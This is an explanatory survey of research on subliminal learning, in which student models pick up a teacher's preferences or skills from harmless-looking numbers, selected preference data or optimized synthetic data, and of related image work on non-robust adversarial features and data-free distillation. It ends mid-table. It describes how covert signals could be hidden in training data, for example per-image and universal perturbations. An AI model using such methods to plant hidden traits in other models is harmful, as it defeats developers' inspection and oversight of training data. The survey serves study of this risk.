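# Can optimized synthetic training data covertly transmit a teacher model's traits to students?

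## Teacher and student models, and what a hidden signal in data would be

Developers often train one machine-learning model, the student, on data that another model, the teacher, writes, alters, labels or scores. They usually want the student to learn something specific, such as how to solve arithmetic problems. In a series of experiments, students trained on harmless-looking data also acquired another property, which the teacher had or someone had tried to instill, and which no reader could have found in the examples. These results cast doubt on developers' usual assumption that students learn little beyond what was intended. In one version of this effect, which researchers call subliminal learning, the student acquires a teacher's preference from data whose meaning is unrelated to that preference, such as lists of numbers.

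Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on an MIT lecture, describe the hidden signal as a statistical bias in the data towards some property. Each example pushes the student's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) very slightly towards that property, and thousands of these pushes add up. Someone who reads the examples one at a time may not notice the signal, because each example carries so little of it. The term "hidden signal" is a bit misleading because it suggests a message in code, and Syla and Li caution that the models do not deliberately encrypt or decrypt anything.

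### Distillation and the two kinds of label

Distillation is training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that took less compute to run. The student can learn from hard labels, which give the teacher's single answer to each input, or from soft labels, which give the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. In their example, a good network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The hard label "car" omits that comparison.

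The network computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each possible answer. If zᵢ is the logit for answer i, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities become large enough for the student to learn from.

The same paper contains what is arguably an early case of a student learning about something absent from its inputs. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits on which they trained a student with soft labels. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Adjusting a single bias term reduced the errors to 14, though they tuned it on the test set, so this second figure is somewhat optimistic. The student could learn about threes because every soft label included the teacher's probability that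 the picture was a 3. Someone who checked only the pictures would have missed this information.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The hard labels are the text itself. The soft labels, which nobody reads, are the full probability distributions, with tens of thousands of numbers per position.

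### Fine-tuning, preference pairs and system prompts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a working model further on pairs of prompts and responses to make each response more probable given its prompt. In one pair from Feng's *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data* (2026), the prompt is a list of three numbers (796, 689 and 494) with a request for up to ten more, and the response is the additional numbers.

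Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a small correction BA, so the model runs on W₀ + BA. B and A are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this shrank the file that stores the result of training from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

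Preference training uses a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. For example, the prompt might ask for a summary of an article, with an accurate summary preferred over a rambling one. Developers used to train a separate reward model on such pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with a single loss, in a method known as DPO. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and it changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

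A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in its Claude apps starts with one that supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours. Experimenters use system prompts to give a teacher a trait easily. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the prompt "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and then asked it for numbers. The teacher's preference for cats lasts only as long as the prompt is there. The student never receives the prompt, so if it starts to favour cats, the change must be in its weights.

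### Sampled, selected and optimized data

Experiments on hidden transfer vary so much that a result from one often does not carry over to another. It helps to sort them by what the experimenters optimized, if anything; what the student acquired; which students acquired it; and who could have noticed.

In most of the well-known experiments, nobody optimizes the training data for its effect on the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard procedure: give a teacher a trait, sample its responses to unrelated queries, fine-tune a student on them, and ask the student about the trait. Whatever passes to the student is a by-product of the teacher having written the data.

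Selecting existing data is a more deliberate method. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used it in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the research behind the MIT lecture. They gave a teacher a system prompt describing a trait, had it score each pair in an existing preference dataset, and kept the top-scoring fraction without adding any new text. When the prompt told the teacher to respond in Spanish, a student trained on the selected pairs responded in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The score measures agreement with the teacher's prompt, so it is only a proxy for the pairs' effect on a student.

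Training data are optimized in the strict sense when the student's training is part of the optimization. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator π to write datasets D that maximize the expected value of Φ(A(D)), where A is the whole procedure of training a model on D and Φ is any differentiable measurement of the resulting model. In one experiment, the generator paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and ordinary training on the paraphrases made part of GPT-2's weights change in the pattern of a QR code.

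The number experiments only partly address whether *optimized* data can covertly transmit a teacher's traits. They establish that a channel exists even when nobody intends to use it, but they don't set an upper limit on what someone could transmit through it deliberately. The optimized experiments don't fully answer the question either. A QR code in a weight matrix is not a behaviour, and the generator that caused it had no such code in its own weights, so "transmitting a teacher's trait" describes the result poorly. Optimized data is also not necessarily covert. In another experiment by Thrush and colleagues, the generator learned to write its paraphrases in a different language, which any reader would notice.

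### Skills and traits

A trait is a lasting tendency in a model's behaviour, such as naming owls as its favourite animal, flattering the user, or cheating when it can. A skill is the ability to do a task correctly. Distillation is meant to transfer skills, so we expect a student to learn arithmetic from worked solutions. If the student also picks up a trait, it is one nobody asked for, and an arithmetic test will not reveal it.

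The distinction between the two is not strict, because a student can also learn skills from unrelated data. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in lists of words, collected its answers to general instructions, and discarded any that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining 11,000 answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. With LoRA restricted to the attention layers of both teacher and student, the figure rose to 59.8%.

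That student could already count a little, so a harder test used a function that no pretraining text could have contained. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly initialized neural network, and a student then trained on the teacher's word lists and general answers. With soft labels, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear fit. With hard labels, the student's predictions explained none of the variance, although it had picked up the correct answer format and always gave four integers separated by commas.

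This complicates Syla and Li's view that subliminal experiments bring out tendencies latent in the student rather than add new information. Their view fits the letter counting and most of the animal preferences, but not the random network.

### What a convincing demonstration needs

Suppose a student names owls more often after training on a teacher's numbers. Fine-tuning on any numbers might have had the same effect. Researchers can test this by training a control student in the same way on matched data from a teacher without the trait.

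*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) gives perhaps the cleanest example. The researchers made two teachers from one vision-language model. They trained the first to pick a target animal in every pair of pictures, and the second on the same pairs with the target chosen half the time. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in unrelated images and wrote numbers from a range set by the count (for four shapes, eight numbers between 25 and 49). The researchers kept an image only if both teachers had given valid answers. Each student, a fresh copy of the base model, trained on one teacher's answers, so the two students' training data differed only in the numbers. Transfer was measured as how much more often the first teacher's student picked the target animal than the second's did, and it reached about 10 percentage points.

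Comparing the student with itself before training is a weaker test than comparing it with a control student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that long training on numbers damaged their students' general command of language. The control students had similar damage but did not acquire the preference, so damage alone does not explain the effect. The natural control for selected data is a random subset of the same size, and for optimized data it would be text from the same generator before optimization.

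Experimenters must also remove overt references to the trait. This is easy when the data consists of numbers, because they can delete everything else. It is harder with soft labels, which are the teacher's next-token probabilities. In a second set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text, which was screened for animal words, and the teacher supplied soft labels for it. Words related to the favoured animal still appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as in the untuned model. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers deleted 43 animal-name tokens from the training signal, so part of the "hidden" signal had been fairly visible in the labels. Some transfer remained when teacher and student shared a base model, but almost none did when a smaller model taught a larger one.

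"Covert" here means that neither people nor language models can recover the trait by reading the examples. Someone who has the teacher's logits, or who can train a student and test it, might still detect the trait.

The test should be in a domain unrelated to the training data. For example, a student trained to count shapes could be tested on which animals it chooses. The test should also rule out mundane explanations. Tang and colleagues checked that their students did not simply produce the animal's name everywhere, by measuring its probability after arithmetic questions. Feng had a language model judge whether each student still wrote coherently, and disregarded those that did not. The system prompt used in the test can also determine the result. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but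 in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

Most experiments give teacher and student a shared initialization, meaning that both start from the same weights, usually those of the same base model. A positive result then leaves open whether the signal would affect any model or only one very similar to the teacher. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by OLMo teachers that favoured cats, dogs or tigers. The student's preference for the teacher's favoured animal never rose above the untrained student's rate.

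Tang and colleagues, who ran thousands of students, did find transfer across initializations, and across model sizes and architectures too. It was much weaker. With hard labels and the same Pythia model on both sides, 97% of runs beat every control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. With a different initialization and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The two results are compatible if numbers carry a preference between unrelated models only faintly and unreliably, which a trial of three animals could easily miss. (Even the label "different initialization" needs checking: Tang and colleagues discovered that some published models released as having different starting weights did not, and had to retrain their own.)

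Failures to transfer should be treated with as much caution as successes. Nief and colleagues reported that the effect disappears at very low and very high LoRA ranks and under full fine-tuning, and concluded that it is an artifact of LoRA. But Feng tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, used up to a million examples instead of the original 10,000, and obtained transfer at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts recovered the teacher's trait in words from some datasets even though a student trained on them in the usual way never showed it.

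## Images labelled by perturbations people cannot see

Image classifiers were an early case of students learning from data that looked wrong to people. A classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "dog" or "truck". If someone changes the pixels in the right way, by too little for a person to notice, the classifier can give a confident wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and many used to think these were glitches caused by overfitting or by quirks of high-dimensional spaces.

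Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these perturbations often exploit patterns that predict the correct class but that people can't see. If that is right, a classifier should be able to learn something from them. To test this, they trained new classifiers on pictures whose only helpful connection to their labels was a perturbation, and the classifiers did well on ordinary pictures.

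### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. One feature might measure how furry the picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful (for some ρ > 0) if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ(x), which usually contains every change below some small size:

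E[ inf_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A feature is non-robust if it is useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse its relationship to the label.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the image by the sign of the total. Ordinary training sets the weights only by how useful the features are for predicting the label, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that no person would recognize.

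An example shows how patterns this faint can matter. Suppose an input has 2,500 independent features with a variance of one, and each has an average of 0.05 when the label is +1 and −0.05 when it is −1. One feature alone gives the right answer 52% of the time. But for label +1, the sum of all the features has an average of 2,500 × 0.05 = 125 and a standard deviation of √2,500 = 50. The sum has the wrong sign only if chance moves it by 2.5 standard deviations, so a classifier that adds up the features is right about 99.4% of the time. Shifting every feature by 0.1 against the label moves each one by only a tenth of its standard deviation, but it puts every average 0.05 on the wrong side of zero, and the same classifier is then wrong about 99.4% of the time.

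The example simplifies a model that Tsipras and colleagues introduced in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In a version from *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022), a classifier scores over 99% on natural inputs and under 0.2% once the perturbation is at least twice the size of each feature's shift. Real classifiers also seem to use weak signals this way. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart, it gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label. Beyond a certain point, adding more of these pixels raised its accuracy but made it less robust.

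A student could also learn to classify clean inputs correctly from the shifted inputs. If each shifted input is given the opposite label, every weak feature again leans 0.05 towards the assigned label, as in the original data, so the student would learn to add up the weak features. This could work even if each input also had one strong feature that matches the true label 95% of the time and is too large for the shift to alter. After the relabelling, the strong feature would point away from the assigned label 95% of the time, so the student would learn to treat it as evidence for the opposite label. That would hurt its accuracy on clean inputs, but the weak features together would outweigh the strong one, and an ideal student would still be right about 97% of the time.

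### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues did much the same thing with photographs:

1. They trained a teacher, an ordinary classifier, on the original training set. It was a ResNet-50, a common type of image network.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list.
3. They adjusted the pixels in 100 small steps to make the teacher assign the picture to the target class, while keeping the total change below a limit.
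4. They replaced the true label with the target class.
5. They trained a new classifier on the perturbed, relabelled pictures and tested it on clean pictures with correct labels.

One of the two datasets was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, each 32 pixels on a side. Perturbations to these images were limited to 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about two levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, has larger photographs in nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

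| Student's training data | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with targets set by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet figures. Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, but dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in Restricted ImageNet, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58% if the test pictures follow the same proportions. The relabelled data would not have taught a student to do that, though, because the random targets were spread evenly over the classes and the fixed rule gave dog pictures some other label.

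The fixed rule is the harder test. With random targets, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its label, so the student can ignore it. Under the fixed rule, the visible content predicts the label very well, so every picture of a cat, for example, is labelled "deer". A student that learned this pattern would call clean cats deer. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by also scoring the CIFAR-10 student against the shifted labels. It gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of clean pictures and the correct one for 43.7%. They then repeated the experiment with a teacher trained to resist perturbations, whose answers such small changes rarely alter. That teacher's student gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%. So the first student's knowledge of the true classes came from the ordinary teacher's perturbations.

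Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment with random targets on five medical datasets. The student scored 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, against 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, against 50% for guessing. But when the researchers blurred the test pictures, changed their contrast or compressed them, the students' accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Classifiers trained on the original pictures also lost a lot of accuracy, falling from 88.6% to 24.9% on PathMNIST.

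These datasets are only partly covert. Nobody could see the perturbations, but anyone who looked at the pictures would notice that the labels were wrong. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that the labels don't have to be wrong. Shifting every class name by one step doesn't change what a student learns, because the names mean nothing to it. So if someone perturbs each picture towards the next class but keeps its correct label, the student should name clean CIFAR-10 pictures one class off, 43.7% of the time on the figures of Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran derived this from their result, not from a new experiment, but the argument seems sound, and a person checking such a training set would find nothing wrong.

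Checking the labels with a second classifier might not help much with the mislabelled version either, because the classifier would approve many of the wrong labels. Nakkiran found that ordinary perturbations aimed at one network made a separately trained network give the same wrong answer in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on how he measured the size of the change. His perturbations were larger than those of Ilyas and colleagues.

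### Passing on robustness

The relabelled pictures taught students a skill, classification. Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes closer to passing on a trait, resistance to perturbations. Developers can produce this resistance directly by adversarial training, which searches for the worst allowed perturbation of each picture and trains the classifier on the result. It minimizes the expected loss on these perturbed pictures rather than on the clean ones, E[max_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} L(x + δ, y)], where L is the classifier's loss, y is the label of picture x, and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed for x.

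The researchers used an adversarially trained teacher to build a "robustified" copy of CIFAR-10. For each picture x, they altered another randomly chosen training picture until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the teacher's penultimate layer, the one just before its output. They did this by minimizing ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where g gives those activations and x_r is the altered picture, and they gave x_r the same label as x. The new picture then had the features the teacher relied on. Its other features came mostly from the random starting picture, so on average they should not have predicted the label.

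Ilyas and colleagues then trained a student on the new pictures, without adversarial training. As a control, they built another version of the dataset with an ordinary teacher and trained a second student on it.

| Classifier | Clean pictures | Perturbed by up to 0.25 | Perturbed by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
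| Student of the adversarially trained teacher | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Student of an ordinary teacher | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The two students trained on pictures made by the same method from the same source, and they learned the task about equally well, but only the adversarially trained teacher's student resisted perturbations. So that student inherited its resistance from its teacher, and a test on clean pictures would not have revealed it. Ilyas and colleagues describe the experiment as a form of distillation that changes only the training set.

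Robustness is an unusual trait, however, because a dataset can pass it on by leaving something out. An ordinary student is fragile because it learns non-robust features, and the robustified pictures contain fewer non-robust features that predict the label. A trait such as a preference for owls is unlikely to spread this way. The intervention was also heavy, with each picture optimized for 1,000 steps and no limit on how far it could move from its starting point.

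The inheritance was also incomplete. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a limit on how much any single colour value could change. With a limit of 3 levels out of 255, the student classified 42.2% of perturbed pictures correctly and its teacher 83.2%. At 8 levels, the student's accuracy fell to 2.0% and the teacher's to 61.6%. They then used the student as the teacher and built another dataset from its activations. The pictures looked much more like those made with an ordinary classifier than like those the student had trained on. Apparently the student had gone back to using non-robust features, so I doubt a model trained on this new dataset would inherit much robustness.

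### Students with other architectures

Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained students with different architectures on the robustified pictures and on the control pictures. This suggests that the altered pictures don't simply encode the teacher's weights, because then only a near-copy of the teacher could learn from them. The researchers also trained five architectures on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule, all perturbed against a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training on the original data.

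Their explanation is that non-robust features are properties of the data. Any network that trains on photographs of cats and trucks will probably find many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that manipulates those patterns affects other networks too. Students in these experiments therefore didn't need the same starting weights as the teacher, whereas in the number experiments a preference passes reliably only between models that share them.

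### Objections from 2019 and a later refinement

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, and the authors answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, thought the perturbations were not essential. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the test set. He also had a teacher that could read handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A student trained on the clothing read 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that a trained model's labels leak information about the model, even when every label is wrong, and that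 the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation.

Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but argued that the student receives the teacher's features. A mediocre classifier may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A student that trains on this mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which often gives the right answer on real pictures. They added that a large set of a teacher's answers isn't always enough to reproduce the teacher, and cited Nakkiran's comment as evidence.

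Nakkiran looked for perturbations that changed one network's answer but left ten others, trained from different random starting points, answering correctly. These perturbations worked on their target at least 98.6% of the time and on a freshly trained network at most 1.7% of the time. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them. The new students identified the true class of clean pictures only 2.5% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 23.7% to 33.2% for students trained on ordinary perturbations. The new students had learned the visible pattern instead, and gave the shifted label for over 70% of the pictures. In his view, some adversarial examples are just bugs in one particular network.

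The authors replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Their thesis was that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples, so fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also thought that Nakkiran's result supported their account of transfer, because other networks did not learn from the perturbations that failed to fool them. This seems right, and it means that checking whether other networks respond to the perturbations at all is a rough test of whether a perturbed dataset could influence an unrelated student.

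Nakkiran's objection that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous is harder to dismiss. He argued that for every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such hybrids, which combine a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. But a perturbation would flip only the useless part of a hybrid, and a student trained on the result would fail on clean pictures. Their students succeeded, so the experiments support the existence of useful non-robust features better than the formal definition does.

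Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different worry, that the student could be learning from robust features. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can nudge it towards the target class. When the targets are random, these nudges are the only connection between the robust features and the labels. To estimate their effect, Goh trained a linear model on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. With the random-target data, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which looks like the Restricted ImageNet figure. Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10. After subtracting 10% from both scores for guessing, robust features account for about a quarter of what the student learned. This is a lower bound, since a more complex model might extract more. With the fixed-rule data, the same method scored 6.8%,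 worse than guessing, so Goh found no leakage there. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly to exclude this explanation.

In 2026, Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure the distinction between bugs and features. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and measure how much the perturbation changes the copies' average answer. They then divide that change by the typical difference in the copies' answers between clean pictures of the classes involved. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changed the copies' answers about as much as swapping the picture for one of the other class. A score near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network.

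On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful perturbations of one level out of 255 scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2% at eight levels. Tiny perturbations therefore mostly exploit bugs, while slightly larger ones mostly manipulate features that other networks share. The same researchers also confirmed the older results. Students trained on ordinary perturbations reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule, while those trained on perturbations built by Nakkiran's method reached 11.3% and 7.8%. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, but those built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time. Developers routinely apply such transformations during training, but these would do little to remove a signal that could teach a student.

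### One perturbation for many images

In all of these experiments, the researchers computed a separate perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single small change that works on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a vector v, no larger than a chosen limit, for which

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ r

where k(x) is the classifier's answer and r is the desired success rate. With changes of at most 10 levels out of 255, they found perturbations that altered the answers of six well-known networks on 78% to 94% of new photographs.

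Someone who wanted to hide a signal in training data would find a universal perturbation convenient, because they could compute it once and add it to any picture. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), Park, Wei and colleagues tested how much students learn from such perturbations. They repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on ten groups of ImageNet photographs, using perturbations that push pictures towards a chosen class. Students trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 74.5% for students trained on per-image perturbations and 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, students reached 23.3% with universal perturbations and 64.3% with per-image ones.

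Park and colleagues then varied the number of pictures for which they computed each perturbation:

| Pictures sharing one perturbation | Student's accuracy on clean pictures | Points lost compared with one perturbation per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 17.4 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 13.2 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 17.1 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 40.2 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 52.7 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 55.4 |

(The last figure is below 23.2% probably because the researchers tuned the training settings for the main comparison but not for this one.) Sharing a perturbation between just two pictures already lowered accuracy by 17 points. Halving the change available to each picture can't explain the drop, because students trained on per-image perturbations of half the size did slightly better than those trained on full-sized ones, reaching 76.6% accuracy.

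Leakage from robust features could in principle explain accuracies this low, so Park and colleagues also tested universal perturbations with targets chosen by a fixed rule. Accuracy fell from 26.5% with random targets to 19.1%, still well above guessing. Universal perturbations therefore seem to contain some non-robust signal, but not much.

Universal perturbations, which many pictures share, are also easier to recognize. When magnified, they show shapes such as bird heads and the outlines of cars, whereas a per-image perturbation looks like noise. The shapes became obvious when about 64 or more pictures shared a perturbation, but by then the perturbations had lost most of their teaching value.

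*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) may help explain why training on universal perturbations gives such different results from training on per-image ones. The paper compares a network's logits for a picture, for a perturbation alone, and for the two added together. With a universal perturbation towards "sea lion", the logits for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the picture, which acted as background noise. With a per-image perturbation, the picture dominated, and the perturbation had an effect only in combination with it.

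This suggests an explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every picture it is applied to, so a student can predict the label by learning to recognize that pattern, which never appears on clean pictures. Per-image perturbations vary with the picture, so the student has to learn a wider range of patterns, including ones that occur naturally. Park and colleagues found that using more universal perturbations helped only marginally, which may seem to count against this explanation. But the perturbations they computed for any one class looked much alike, so the student may have been learning nearly the same pattern each time.

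Universal perturbations also transfer between models less well than per-image ones, at least when the aim is a particular answer. Park and colleagues computed both kinds on one network and tried them on two others, one of which had the same architecture. For every class, the universal perturbations produced the intended answer less often. Zhang and colleagues tested universal perturbations across five architectures. The perturbations made other networks give some wrong answer on 35% to 83% of pictures, but the intended answer, "sea lion", on at most 1.6%. The exceptions were transfers between VGG-16 and VGG-19, two closely related networks, where the rates for the intended answer were 13.7% in one direction and 44.5% in the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported that universal perturbations generalize well across networks, but they counted any change of answer as a success, whereas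 giving a student a specific trait requires a specific effect.

A reusable hidden signal for images therefore looks much less promising than one computed separately for each example. The results don't rule it out, since 23% is still more than 10%, and Park and colleagues optimized their perturbations to change a trained classifier's answer rather than to teach a student. A perturbation optimized to teach might do better.

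### Why text is a different case

A pixel can change by one level out of 255, but text can only be altered by replacing whole tokens, which a reader can see. A hidden signal in text must therefore consist of choices between alternatives that all look unremarkable, such as one number rather than another in a list. A limit on the size of a perturbation does not measure how well such choices escape notice.

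Each text example also has less room for a hidden signal. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values a researcher can adjust slightly, while a list of ten numbers has only a few dozen digits. A signal in text therefore probably has to build up over many examples, as it does when someone selects existing data by a score that sums weak preferences.

The larger difference is that the image students learned to recognize classes that real photographs contain, using patterns that other networks would also learn on their own. This is why the signal could transfer to a new network with random starting weights and a different architecture. No comparable pattern connects a list of numbers to a preference for owls, so a model unrelated to the teacher would have no basis for associating the two. Easy transfer between image networks is therefore a poor guide to transfer between language models.

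How students are trained may also matter. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where every example has a label. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of unlabelled text before fine-tuning on a teacher's data, so it starts with associations that an image network with random weights doesn't have.

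## Distillation without the original data

Unlike the relabelling experiments, which trained students on altered photographs, data-free distillation uses no real pictures. The developer synthesizes inputs with the teacher's help and trains the student on the teacher's outputs for them. This is useful when a company releases a model but keeps its training data, which may be private, commercially valuable or too large to share (Micaelli and Storkey, 2019, *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*). The synthetic training sets are hard to check because many of the inputs look like noise to a person.

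### Searching for inputs on which teacher and student disagree

Micaelli and Storkey train two networks against each other. A generator G turns random numbers z into an image x, and the student S learns to match the teacher T on that image. Both networks train on the same measure of disagreement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(T(x) ‖ S(x)) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ / sᵢ)

Here tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class i. The divergence is zero when they agree completely. Each round of training has three steps:

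1. The generator produces a batch of images from fresh random numbers.
2. The generator's weights take one gradient step that increases the divergence. The teacher's weights stay fixed.
3. The student's weights take ten gradient steps that reduce the divergence on the new images.

Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of image, the generator can increase the divergence between them only by producing another kind. In a two-dimensional toy version, the synthetic points moved along the decision boundaries until the student's boundaries were indistinguishable from the teacher's.

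Early in training, the images looked like coarse textures. After about a tenth of the run, most were fine patterns that meant little to people, though the teacher gave the class it ranked highest an average probability of about 0.8. Micaelli and Storkey observed that the generator produced adversarial examples, and cited Ilyas and colleagues to explain why a student could learn from them anyway.

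The data-free student also matched the teacher's reactions to perturbed pictures much more closely than a student distilled on real pictures did, a similarity that an accuracy test would miss. Micaelli and Storkey changed the pixels of real test pictures step by step until the student switched to another class, and recorded how much probability each network gave the new class along the way. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's and data-free student's probabilities differed by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.68 for the student distilled on real pictures. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the differences were 0.09 and 0.64.

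### Rebuilding pictures from the teacher's stored statistics

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, took another route, which they call DeepInversion. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations during training and store a running mean and variance for them. A trained network therefore carries a rough summary of the pictures it trained on. DeepInversion starts from random noise x̂, picks a class y, and adjusts the pixels to minimize

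L(x̂, y) + R(x̂) + α Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x̂) − μₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − σ²ₗ‖ )

where L is small when the teacher assigns x̂ to class y, R penalizes unnaturally rough images, and μₗ and σ²ₗ are the mean and variance stored at layer l. The weight α sets how closely the synthetic pictures must match those statistics.

The stored statistics accounted for most of the gain. With L alone, a CIFAR-10 student reached 13.6% accuracy, barely above guessing. Adding R raised accuracy to 30.0%, and also adding the statistics raised it to 91.4%. An adaptive version, which also rewards pictures on which teacher and student disagree, reached 93.3%.

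| Method | Dataset | Teacher | Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-2, 2.2 million weights | WRN-16-1, 0.2 million weights | 94.7% | 83.7% |
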